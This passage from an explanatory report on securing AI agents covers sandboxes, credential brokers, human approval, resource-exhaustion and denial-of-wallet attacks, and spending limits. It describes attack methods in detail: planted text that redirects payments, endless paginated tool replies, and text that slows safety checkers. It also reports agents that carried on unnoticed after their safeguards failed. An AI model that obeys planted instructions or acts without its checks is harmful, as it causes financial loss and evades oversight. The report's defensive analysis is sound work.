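In tests by Singh and Srinivasa, a sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent could no longer upload its reports. It completed 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. They then added a program outside the sandbox that sent requests to approved services for the agent. This let the agent upload reports again, but secrets also leaked again because the program checked where each request was going and not what it contained.

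A filter that blocked any request containing a line from a sensitive file stopped direct copies but missed secrets in a slightly different form. In a further test, allowing only reports that exactly matched the expected content stopped both attacks, but also blocked reports with harmless formatting differences. A more tolerant version allowed those reports and still stopped the attacks. That test had only four runs, and all the experiments used one model and a few invented tasks. The approach also suits standard reports better than replies to customers, whose content nobody can specify in advance.

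A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the agent's keys. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the broker checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. A poisoned package in the agent's process would then have no key to steal. It could still send requests through the broker while the agent was running, but the attacker couldn't use the key after the company shut the agent down.

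The broker becomes a valuable target, like the LiteLLM gateway, so it should run separately and accept only the requests the agent needs. *aiAuthZ* describes a gateway on a separate machine that allows payments only to known recipients. The gateway blocked every payment the models attempted because of planted text. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%.

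| Control | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Check on tool calls | Calls that break a rule about tools or arguments | Harmful calls that fit the rules; actions hidden in a script |
| Sandbox | Access to files and programs outside the permitted area | Misuse of anything inside it |
| Outbound network limits | Connections to unapproved addresses | Secrets sent to an approved service |
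| Credential broker | Theft of the keys it holds | Harmful requests that the broker accepts |

### Human approval

A person could have approved the new recipient that the gateway blocked. Human approval is most useful when fixed rules can't determine whether an action is legitimate and a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when an agent is paying a new account for the first time, deleting live data or releasing a package.

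Human approval works better after automatic checks have handled most of the decisions. When a person reviewed Progent's initial rules and every proposed expansion, the share of successful attacks fell from 1.0% to zero. The automatic checks had already stopped nearly all the attacks, and the reviewer saw only a small share of the rule changes.

People are likely to pay less attention if they have to approve everything. Suppose the support assistant answers 500 emails a day and asks for approval twice per email. At ten seconds each, these approvals would take almost three hours a day. Nearly all the requests would be legitimate, so an employee who approved them without reading would seldom notice a problem.

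Most requests deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better measure is how many harmful requests they refuse during normal work. The reviewer in the Progent experiment was specifically looking for inappropriate rules, so the result is weak evidence of how well a busy employee would spot them.

Tracking where data came from can reduce how often an agent has to question its user. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that hides untrusted text from the model that plans its actions. The agent asks the user only when an action would break a rule about trust or confidentiality.

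On 28 simulated websites, SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate the output of any model that read untrusted text. They adapted two earlier systems to give the same protection by asking for more approvals. With a limit of eight approvals, SPIDES completed more tasks than either. However, SPIDES relies on website owners to label which parts of their pages are trustworthy or confidential, so it couldn't offer the same protection on today's websites.

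Resilient Cyber, in a summary of OWASP's list for agents, warns that an agent may give a convincing reason for a harmful action. An approval screen should therefore take its facts from the tool call, not from the agent's explanation. For a payment, it could show the recipient, the amount, whether the company has paid that account before and which document supplied the number. If the agent later changes any of these details, the system should ask for approval again.

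### Misusing the rights a task requires

An agent can cause harm without breaking any of these rules. In 8 of 288 attacks on the banking tasks, the agent under NOMOS's rules sent the payment described in the planted instruction to someone the user had paid before. The attacker didn't receive the money, but the user hadn't asked for the payment. The rule allowed it because many legitimate payments also go to previous recipients.

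The support assistant has the same weakness. The developers can restrict it to one customer's order and one email address, but they can't write every reply in advance. If outside sellers can attach notes to orders, a dishonest one could write a note that makes the assistant tell the customer to pay a delivery fee on a fraudulent website. The access controls would permit the lookup, the recipient and the use of the email tool. CapLite has this gap too, because it restricts where a message goes but not what it contains.

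A customer could also falsely claim that a parcel never arrived and ask for a refund. An access check can confirm that the assistant may issue refunds, but not that the customer is telling the truth. Companies face the same problem with human employees, and they use refund limits and later reviews to contain the losses. An assistant could approve hundreds of false claims before anyone noticed, so the company also needs a limit on total refunds. For example, the company could let the assistant approve small refunds up to a daily total and send the rest to an employee.

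## How can an agent be made to stop working?

An ordinary denial-of-service attack takes many requests because the server does little work to answer each one. An agent may do hours of work in response to one sentence, so a single request can be enough. For example, an attacker needs only seconds to type a request to download and summarize a 50-gigabyte file.

One way to stop an agent is to overload its language model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for prompts that make a model write for as long as it can. Finding one usually cost less than a dollar. On a test server, five to ten such prompts a minute cut the model's total output to about 1% of its normal rate. A limit on requests per minute wouldn't stop this attack, because ordinary users send prompts just as often.

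Most agents use a model run by a large provider, which keeps one customer's requests from slowing down another's. The server that runs the agent's tools and stores its files usually has less protection. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines how attackers can use up that server's memory and disk space. Unlike crashes caused by a bug in a library, these attacks happen while the software is working as designed.

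### Data that the agent doesn't delete

How an attacker fills a server depends on how long the agent keeps its data. Luo and colleagues examined 20 popular open-source agents and found 2,025 places in the code where a user's request might make the agent store too much data. They then tested which of these an attacker could exploit.

| When the agent releases the data | What the attacker has to do | Places in the code | Flaws found |
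|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | Fill the server with a single request | 1,566 | 17 |
| At the end of the chat session | Send many requests in one session | 286 | 5 |
| Never | Send many requests, in any number of sessions | 173 | 14 |

One agent released its data after each turn, but a user could ask it to open the same large web page 1,000 times in a single turn. The agent kept every copy and ran out of memory before it finished. Another agent saved the result of every database query until the session ended. By default, it didn't send old results back to the model, so the model's context limit didn't stop them from accumulating.

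A third agent downloaded files for tasks such as literature reviews and never deleted them. Its developers limited each download to 30 seconds, enough for about 300 megabytes, and each session to about ten turns, but a user could always start a new session. If an attacker opened 1,000 sessions and downloaded one 300-megabyte file in each, the agent would need 300 gigabytes of disk space. A 10-gigabyte disk, the default size in the researchers' tests, would be full after 34 such downloads, which would take 17 minutes even if they ran one after another.

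The agent's limits applied to each download and each session, but all users shared the disk. This makes data that an agent never deletes especially risky. Such data accounted for only 9% of the places in the code but 14 of the 36 flaws.

Developers keep so much data because they can't predict which files the agent will need later. They also keep records for their own use. In the five best-known agents, 62.1% of the places that stored data permanently were for purposes such as logging, and the rest belonged to tools such as downloaders.

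These attacks are hard to recognize because each request looks normal and none requires prompt injection. An attacker can also fill the disk almost completely and then leave. The next user's ordinary request then causes the failure, so that user appears responsible.

### How the researchers found the flaws

Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, a tool that searches an agent's source code for instructions that add data to memory or write to disk. It works out when the agent releases that data, and excludes instructions that users can't influence or that already have a size limit.

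A language model then writes requests that should make the agent run each remaining instruction. AgentDoS sends these requests to a working copy of the agent and measures how much memory or disk space they use. The model rewrites the most promising ones until the agent stops responding or 20 minutes pass. When data lasts for a whole session, AgentDoS sends all its requests in the same session.

AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents it tested, including AutoGPT, Dify and Langflow. Fifteen had CVE numbers when Luo and colleagues published the study. Each agent ran on the smallest server it supports, and an attacker would need longer to fill a larger one.

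The agents probably contain more such flaws. The researchers checked a random sample of 103 places that AgentDoS hadn't flagged, about 5% of the total, and found two vulnerable. At that rate, AgentDoS would have missed about 39 flaws, roughly as many as it found. An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain, but it casts doubt on the researchers' claim that AgentDoS detects 94.7% of flaws, a figure that counts only those two as missed.

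One of the missed flaws involved path traversal, the file-path trick described earlier. The agent SuperAGI deletes everything in its working folder after each session, but an attacker could choose a file name that placed the download outside that folder, where it stayed on the disk permanently.

### Agents that never finish

An agent can also stop being useful because it keeps repeating the same steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop. It requires a feedback path, which is a route through the program by which the result of one step leads to another model call, tool call or agent run. Every agent has such a path because the framework returns each tool result to the model. The path becomes dangerous when it has no firm limit.

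One example is in the open-source agent application Bisheng. When the model's output includes a web search request, the code adds the search to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the output contains no search request. Each round makes the conversation longer.

A model usually stops after a few searches, but whether it stops depends on text that an attacker may have written. For example, an attacker could write a web page saying that the complete answer is on a second page, and then write the same thing on the second page about a third. A firm limit has to come from ordinary code that counts the rounds or measures the time, regardless of what the model returns.

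Loops can also happen without an attacker. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA tried again whenever the model returned an empty reply, each time adding a message that asked for "a real output". It had no limit on retries, so a fault that produced only empty replies could have kept it running indefinitely.

LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's agent library all let developers limit the number of steps an agent takes. These limits work only if they cover the whole feedback path. Suppose the support assistant may make at most ten model calls for each draft, and a second program rejects unsuitable drafts and starts the assistant again. Each restart resets the count. After 200 rejected drafts, the assistant could have made 2,000 calls without exceeding its limit of ten. The developers need a second limit, on the number of drafts, or a single limit on all the work for one email.

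Hou and colleagues built a program that searches source code for such loops and ran it on 6,549 Python projects. It found 74 possible failures, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code. The most common type was an unlimited retry after an error (17 cases). Another 16 were unlimited series of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no turn limit.

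The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but the share of all agents that can loop forever may be different. The researchers chose public projects that used one of eight frameworks and had at least one star on GitHub, so the sample doesn't represent the agents that companies run privately. Their program also looks only for loops visible in the code, so it can't detect an agent that keeps taking different but useless steps.

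The program also missed seven visible loops that two other methods, both based on language models, found. The researchers used those methods only on the 264 projects where the program had first found something suspicious, so the comparison doesn't cover the other 6,285. The program's results also vary between runs because a language model filters its findings. Two later runs found only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

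### Slowing down the model that checks actions

Some agents use a second model to check each action before it runs, as in the Auto mode of Claude Code described in the previous section. The agent has to wait for the result. If the checking model also reads the web pages and emails that the agent has read, an attacker can plant text in them to slow down the check.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on eight models in *From Shield to Target*. The planted text made the models write 13 to 63 times as much analysis as harmless text of the same length did. The attack works even if the checker eventually makes the right decision, because the agent is idle while it waits.

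The researchers also attacked complete agents. On average, checks took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long as normal, depending on where the researchers planted the text. In the worst case, a check took 148 times as long, or more than 12 minutes. When several agents shared a checker, those handling harmless content had to wait 113 to 146 seconds while it processed the planted text.

A common filter for prompt injection didn't detect the planted text, which looked like an ordinary safety analysis. Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable checker would be even easier to delay because it follows the planted structure more faithfully. Their evidence is mixed. In a test with web pages, the attack made the older GPT-4o-mini take 27.6 times as long, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 6.9 times as long. However, the researchers had designed the planted text for a different model, so the comparison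 is weak evidence of how well either would resist an attack designed for it.

An attacker can't easily cause this kind of delay in a check written in ordinary code. A rule that compares a recipient with a list of approved addresses takes about the same time whatever the email says. Companies can use such rules for most actions and leave only the unclear cases to a model. This reduces the number of actions an attacker can delay and speeds up normal work.

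### Time limits

Every tool call needs a time limit because the agent normally waits for the tool to finish. *MalTool* (2026) describes how a malicious tool can stall an agent with an endless loop, repeated retries or a long pause. A legitimate tool can cause the same delay if the service it depends on stops responding.

A tool may still be running after a framework reports that it has timed out. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that didn't involve a model. In some of them, the tool's action took effect after the framework had reported a timeout. One framework kept the program waiting past the deadline, and the action still took effect. Another refused to set a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which is safer because developers learn about the problem before the agent goes into use.

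Suppose the support assistant issues a refund and the payment service responds slowly. The framework reports a timeout, so the assistant tries again, and the customer may receive two refunds. The usual solution is to give each refund a unique number so the payment service can recognize the second request as a repeat. Developers can also run each tool in a separate process that the operating system can shut down, but this won't cancel a request that has already reached another company.

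Canceling a task has the same weakness. Khan found that an action could still take effect after the framework had confirmed the cancellation. Khan proposes sending every action through a separate program that refuses actions from canceled tasks. In one test, the program added about a millisecond to each action. It can block only the actions that go through it, so developers have to make sure that no tool can bypass it.

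### Storage and step limits

AutoGPT's developers fixed their download flaw by limiting each file to 100 megabytes and each task's folder to 1 gigabyte, and by having the agent delete the folder when the task ends. More than 300 research papers of 3 megabytes each would fit in that folder, so most literature reviews could still finish, but an agent that edits video would need more space.

These limits apply to single tasks, so thirty tasks could still use 30 gigabytes. The server also needs a limit on how many tasks run at once. The operating system can limit the agent's total storage wherever it puts its files, which would also have limited SuperAGI's misplaced downloads. Logs need a separate limit because deleting a task's folder may not remove them.

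A step limit should not reset when an agent retries. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that divides a job into fixed subtasks and gives each a single allowance of model use. Retrying a subtask or changing the plan doesn't renew its allowance. A failed subtask can draw on a reserve shared by the whole job, but that isn't refilled either. The system also limits the length of each call, the size of each tool result and the total time.

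Software outside the agent enforces all these limits, but developers have to define the subtasks in advance and provide a way to confirm that each one is finished. This is practical for processing a return, where the order database shows whether a refund went through, but much harder for open-ended research.

Any fixed limit will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Developers can reduce this by measuring how many model calls normal tasks need before setting the limit. If an assistant needs fewer than eight calls for nearly all support emails, a limit of 20 leaves plenty of room. When the assistant reaches the limit, it should save its work and pass the email to an employee, since starting again would mean paying for the same work twice.

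### Keeping users separate

Per-user limits prevent one person from taking all the shared capacity. An attacker who fills their own storage quota loses only their own access. Similar limits can also cap the number of tasks each user runs at once and the time a shared checker spends on each user's actions.

A company that runs its own model can also divide the model's time among requests. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest letting each request produce about 1,024 tokens before the server turns to the next one. This prevents one long answer from blocking everyone else, but people who need long answers wait longer.

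Separate quotas work less well when an attacker can create many accounts. Anyone can email the support assistant without an account. Its developers could reserve part of its capacity for messages verified as coming from known customers. A flood from new addresses would then delay other new correspondents but not everyone.

### When the checker is unavailable

When a check on an agent's action times out, the system can either allow the action or block it. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with a shopping agent that completed 5 of 10 tasks when nobody attacked it. They then attacked its checker, which had a time limit of 30 seconds. When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed 6 tasks, but 17 checks timed out and the agent submitted an unchecked payment in one task. When the system blocked actions after a timeout, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed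 only 3 tasks. With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be due to chance, but the unchecked payment shows why it is dangerous to allow every action that times out.

Developers sometimes write code that allows an action when a safety check fails, without realizing it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examines an optional safety checker in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The checker asks a model whether a proposed action follows the security policy. If the request failed, or the reply was empty or unreadable, the code allowed the action. Two later safeguards would have blocked the action if the checker had reported an error, but it returned an ordinary approval.

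In 30 of the 40 agent systems they studied, the researchers found code that treated a failed or invalid model reply as a normal result. Not all of that code was meant to prevent harmful actions. Still, developers should test what their agent does when its checker is disconnected, because normal use won't reveal this mistake.

The model shouldn't make this decision either. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues described earlier, some agents carried on after a safeguard failed. In 39 of the 50 runs in which an agent lost its protection after a fault, it still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong. If several applications share a scanning service, for example, an attacker who controls one can cause such a failure by using up the service's request quota.

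Whether an agent stops should depend on the harm that an unchecked action could do. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a control system for robots that rejects ordinary actions when its checker fails but still permits a few emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help. Blocking every action could be dangerous if the robot was moving or holding something.

The support assistant could follow a similar rule. Without its checker, it could still look up the sender's order and draft a reply, but it shouldn't send the reply or issue a refund. The drafts would wait for an employee or for the checker to return. If a second checker provides the same protection, the assistant could use that and continue. Ma and colleagues found that when a service failed, helping agents find a safe alternative raised one model's rate of safely completed tasks by 22.2 percentage points compared with only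 blocking the unsafe action. The benefit varied between models.

Blocking unchecked drafts still lets an attacker delay replies by slowing the checker. The company can limit that delay by setting a short time limit on each check and having enough employees available to handle the drafts. Recovering the money from hundreds of refunds the assistant had issued without a check would be much harder.

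## How can an agent be made to overspend, and which limits hold?

An agent can complete every task correctly and still cost far more than it should. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone causes this on purpose, for example through the text a tool returns, but ordinary bugs can cause similar bills.

### Why the agent pays for the same text again

The framework resends the whole conversation at every model call, including each earlier tool result (see the first section). If a returns service sends the support assistant 5,000 tokens after the first model call, the company pays for those tokens on every later call. Some providers store the conversation themselves, but they can still charge for the old text each time the model reads it.

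Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculate how this adds up. If the initial prompt has *P* tokens and the average tool result has *T*, the first call reads *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and so on. The total input over *N* calls is

*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2·*T*.

This is the formula from the first section, except that it counts only tool results as growth. The framework also resends the model's own replies, so the true total is slightly higher.

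If each call resends a 2,000-token prompt and all earlier tool results, at 5,000 tokens each, twenty calls use 990,000 input tokens, 495 times as many as the first call. Only 40,000 of those come from the prompt. Forty calls use 3.98 million, about four times as many as twenty. At $3 per million input tokens, twenty calls cost $2.97 and forty cost $11.94.

### What caching changes

With prompt caching, a provider can save its work on the beginning of a context and reuse it for the next call. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading the stored text costs a tenth of the normal price on most models.

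In the example above, each call could read the old conversation from a five-minute cache and store only the newest tool result. Twenty calls would then cost about $0.63 instead of $2.97, and forty would cost $1.87 instead of $11.94. Caching saves around 80% here, but doubling the calls still triples the bill.

These savings require each call to arrive before the cache expires. If a tool always took six minutes to answer, the agent would have to store the whole conversation again at every call, and the twenty calls would cost 25% more than without caching. A malicious tool could delay its answers deliberately.

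The caching discount also requires the beginning of the context to stay the same, so developers can lose it by putting the current time at the top of the prompt. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) recommends putting information that changes at the end of the developers' instructions. It found that caching reduced the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80% with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

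Caching may save a company much less with other providers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced costs by 50.2% on Mistral's service but by only 0.9% on Groq's, where 2% of the input came from the cache.

### A tool that keeps the agent busy

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks by someone who controls a remote tool that the agent already uses. The attacker doesn't need the victim's passwords or access to their computer. In one example, a user asks for a report, and the tool returns padding along with a message that it has found 200 partial matches and that the search continues on page 2. The agent requests the next page, gets a similar reply, and pays for all the earlier padding again.

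Other versions of the attack started with short replies and lengthened them later, sent the agent back and forth between several tools, or asked the model for long analyses. None of them required the agent to break a rule or reveal any data.

The researchers ran 243 sessions with six families of models, including some with harmless tools. In the most extreme case, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The ratio is so high partly because each session began with a request of only two to ten tokens. In the earlier example, shortening the initial prompt from 2,000 tokens to 100 would raise the ratio from 495 to 9,520, even though the bill would fall slightly. Sessions with harmless tools reached ratios as high as 209.

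The cost in dollars is more informative. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. The average attack session cost $0.82, and 51 of the 69 attack sessions with a known price cost more than $0.10. If the support assistant's returns service became malicious and each of 500 daily emails cost $0.82, the company would pay $410 a day, instead of $7 at the average cost of a harmless session.

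The comparison includes only nine harmless sessions with a known price, and they were often shorter than the attacks. When the researchers separately compared attack and harmless sessions with four tool calls each, the attack sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from keeping the agent working, and an agent that gives up early is hard to exploit. With Llama 3.3, all nine sessions of the simplest attack ended within two turns.

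### Why the published ratios differ

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious tool can increase costs by up to 658 times. The paper's tool server requires the model to include a long list of numbers in every call, supposedly for calibration. The server accepts the list, requests another, and returns the correct answer only after several rounds. Under attack, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request, compared with 87 normally.

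This ratio measures output tokens, which usually cost several times as much as input tokens. It also depends heavily on how much the model normally writes. Seed-32B wrote even more under attack, 85,037 tokens, but its ratio was only 66 because it normally wrote 1,298.

The agents in that experiment ran in a simulator with prepared tool replies. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar trick in a real installation of OpenClaw, using a malicious skill that asked for long lists of numbers. The agents had shell access, and the models often wrote short scripts to produce the numbers, so they never wrote more than about 5,300 tokens per request.

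The attack still raised costs because every extra step sent OpenClaw's long instructions and the growing conversation to the model again. Total input was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of a normal request, depending on the model and the length of the lists. With the longest lists, the cost of a request rose from $0.02 to $0.29 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from $0.19 to $1.01 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude failed to return the answer at that length.

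Those costs are upper limits, because Dong and colleagues priced all input at the full rate even though more than 90% of it was cached in these two cases. If the cached input had been billed at a tenth of the full price, the Claude request would have cost about $0.21 instead of $1.01.

| Attack | What the ratio compares | Highest ratio | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded tool results | All input in a session with the input of its first call | 14,293 | Test program using real models |
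| Long lists in tool calls | Output for a request with output for the same request and an honest tool | 658 | Simulator |
| Malicious OpenClaw skill | All input for a request with all input for a normal request | 16.40 | Real OpenClaw installation |

The attack on OpenClaw has the lowest ratio partly because a normal request there already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. These ratios therefore can't show which attack would cost a company the most. That depends on the extra cost per task and how often an attacker can cause it.

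Filters that look for dangerous content are unlikely to help. The monitoring models that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because the tool's text looked like part of a normal procedure and the final answer was usually correct. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped spending, but the attack often used most of what they allowed.

### Overspending without an attacker

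*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, reported between 2023 and April 2026. In the most expensive one, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code repeatedly tried to shorten its own conversation history. In the framework Mastra, a monitoring component sometimes sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. At $3 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $6.

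Khan searched the public issue pages of 21 agent projects on GitHub for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each had at least 1,000 stars, and either offered a spending or token limit or had an issue about excessive costs. Of 167 possible cases, Khan kept 110: the 63 confirmed cases, 28 in which the developers acknowledged a missing or broken safeguard, 14 requests for new spending controls and five borderline reports.

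The most common cause was an agent repeating a failed step, which accounted for 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that users couldn't see properly. A growing context caused 13, a missing spending limit 12, and work passed to several sub-agents 11. These counts are approximate because two people who sorted the entries by cause often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.44 on the same scale as in the ClawHub review, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 on whether an entry was a bug report, a feature request or something else.

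The catalog shows that the same problems recur in projects with different developers. It can't show how often agents overspend, since Khan looked for projects with signs of the problem and didn't count the agents that stayed within their budgets. It also leaves out companies that don't report their bugs publicly. The number of cases rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then.

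As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without first searching for budget problems and found reports of them in 12. This makes it less likely that the problem is confined to a few badly written frameworks. But a large project can have thousands of users and only one such report, so the 60% rate is a poor guide to any one user's risk.

Khan also observes that none of the overruns in the catalog was prevented before a user had paid for it. This is almost inevitable, because the catalog only collects overruns, and people have no reason to report an agent that stopped in time.

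### Reserving money before each call

Step limits like those in the previous section don't reliably limit spending, because one step can cost a hundred times as much as another. A spending limit has to count money or tokens. It also has to block a call before it runs, since the company can't cancel the charge afterwards.

Suppose the support assistant may spend $1 on a task and has already spent $0.93. The next call would send 20,000 tokens and could return up to 4,000. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the call could cost $0.12. A program that checks only the amount already spent would allow it, and the total could reach $1.05. To prevent this, the program can try to reserve the full $0.12 before the call and refuse the call because only $0.07 remains. After a permitted call, the program charges the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget.

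Khan compared six controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent budget. The step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen let the agent exceed the budget in all 30 runs, as did LiteLLM's gateway and another tool that counted money only after each call. Khan's own program, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded the budget. The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they are closer to one test of each control than to 30. Khan's program also stayed within budget in a further 160 runs with varying randomness.

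Reservations make an agent stop early if the estimates are too high. Khan's default method reserves about six times the actual cost on average. When Khan added it to an existing agent framework with a five-cent budget, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest with almost a fifth of the money unspent. Asking the provider to count the tokens first makes the estimate nearly exact, but adds one to two seconds per call.

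Reservations can also be too low. Some models reason at length before answering, and providers may charge for this hidden text even when it exceeds the requested output limit. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning for these models. The company also has to update its estimates when the provider changes its prices.

### One budget for several sub-agents

An agent may divide a task among several sub-agents that work at the same time. If they share a budget, each may see enough money for its own call before the others have recorded their spending. Khan tested this with three sub-agents and a shared budget of 60 units. Each sub-agent checked the budget, saw that nothing had been spent, and made a call that cost 23 units. Together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 runs.

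There are two simple ways to prevent it. A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money. Alternatively, the main agent can give each sub-agent its own share. Both methods prevented overspending in every run, but they allowed different amounts of work:

| Control | Total budget | Sub-agents that ran | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
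| Shared budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Separate shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Separate shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

Each call reserved 31 units. When 60 units were divided equally among three sub-agents, each got only 20 and couldn't start, although the whole budget would have covered two calls. A shared budget with a lock is therefore better when money is tight or some sub-agents need much more than others, while separate shares are better at stopping one sub-agent from using all the money, for instance after a malicious tool has trapped it.

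Khan wrote the budget program in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that lets two sub-agents spend the same money. This protects developers who forget to add the lock. Most agent frameworks use Python, which has no such check, so their developers have to write the lock correctly and test it with several sub-agents running at once.

### Shortening the history

An agent costs less to run if it stops resending old tool results, but it may need them later. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old results on the same tasks: keeping the full text, deleting it, and replacing it with a short list of facts. Ordinary code wrote the list, without another model call.

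Keeping the full text cost 21% to 36% more than summarizing or deleting old results. On 12 tasks that required information from earlier steps, agents with summaries completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Agents whose old results had been deleted completed only 2 with either provider. Summaries clearly worked better than deletion on these tasks, but someone has to decide which facts to keep. For a returns service, these could be the order number, the deadline and the refund amount. The choice would be much harder for an agent doing open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

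A summary also doesn't stop the agent from making more calls. A malicious tool could keep sending short replies marked as having another page, so the company still needs a spending limit.

### Tasks that legitimately cost more

A limit that is low enough to stop an attack may also stop a long but legitimate task. Zhang and colleagues combined limits on context length, context growth, tool calls and cost. Even their loosest settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks that lasted more than one turn. But their middle settings allowed only five tool calls in a row, which interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps.

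The limit on growth was the most useful for early detection. It stopped most kinds of attack at the second or third model call and interrupted only 2 of 1,050 harmless sessions. An attacker can avoid it by making the replies grow slowly, and then another limit has to end the session.

The researchers then tried a budget that increases as the agent makes progress. The agent started with $0.10 for each task. It could spend up to $0.13 after completing 7 of 10 steps and up to $0.16 after completing all 10, which left money for the final answer. Ordinary code checked the steps, so neither the model nor a tool could get more money by falsely claiming progress. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks with this budget and 13 of 24 under a fixed $0.10 limit. The fixed limit interrupted nine tasks, while the progress-based budget interrupted none.

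Part of this improvement came from the larger budget. The researchers didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16, which might have worked just as well on these harmless tasks. Test order also affected the results. Under the fixed limit, 4 of 12 tasks finished when it was tested first, but 9 of 12 finished when it was tested second and more of the text was already cached. The main advantage of a progress-based budget is that an attack that prevents progress can't make the agent spend more than the initial $0.10.

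In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of *Bounded Autonomy*, the system described earlier that gives each subtask a single allowance. It sets allowances from records of normal runs and reserves tokens before each model call. The tests used simulated customer-service tasks, mainly for airlines, shops, banks and phone companies. Without an attack, agents running Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task, both with and without the system.

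They then attacked the agents in three ways. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens without the system | Tokens saved by the system | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 22.5% | From 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | 76.9% | Down 3 percentage points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | From 43% to 48% |

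The system saved the most against large tool results, which added the most tokens without protection. The false errors added only about 40,000 tokens even without protection, so no limit could have saved much. Against repeated extra text, the system saved money but also caused more tasks to fail.

Across all attack strengths, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the reserve for interrupted subtasks and 21% to 31% without it. The comparison doesn't show how much each of the other safeguards contributed. The system's simple limit on the size of tool results may account for much of the 76.9%, and companies could adopt that limit without dividing every job into subtasks.

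### Who pays when a limit is reached?

A spending limit caps the bill, but the agent may stop working once it reaches the limit. As with storage, separate limits for each task and sender would make it harder for one attacker to use up the support assistant's whole daily budget. The company would still need the overall limit in case the attacker used many email addresses.

Spending limits enforced by the model provider are harder to bypass because they apply even if the company's own software has a bug. However, they often cover a whole account, and one provider can't count what an agent spends with another. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting a limit for the account and smaller ones for each application and task, with the lowest applicable limit always taking effect.

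### Stolen model keys

A limit in the company's own software doesn't apply to someone who steals the company's model key and contacts the provider directly. The thief can use the model for any purpose, and the provider charges the company. The malware in LiteLLM and the attackers on Langflow servers looked for such keys.

In May 2024, Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud credentials from a vulnerable web server and used them to reach Anthropic's Claude models, apparently to sell access to others. Sysdig calculated that, in the worst case, attackers using the account's full quota could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day. This would also prevent the owner from using the models.

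A low spending limit at the provider reduces the possible loss. Giving each application its own key lets the company see which application is spending too much and cancel its key without stopping the others. The credential broker described earlier also makes the keys harder to steal.

Strangers can also use a company's model without stealing a key. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service for other programs. They cite a project that used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot as a free model for writing code. Anyone could misuse the support assistant in the same way by emailing it programming questions. Its developers could limit the length of each reply and, before the first model call, have ordinary code check that the sender has an order.

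## Is securing agents ordinary information security?

Lock files, narrowly scoped tokens, sandboxes and spending limits come from ordinary software, and they would have reduced the damage in most of the incidents described so far. Some specialists conclude that companies mainly need to apply established practice properly. Others argue that established practice can't fully protect an agent, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from data. The two sides recommend many of the same controls but disagree about how much risk remains once a company has adopted them.

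### Agents as software with accounts

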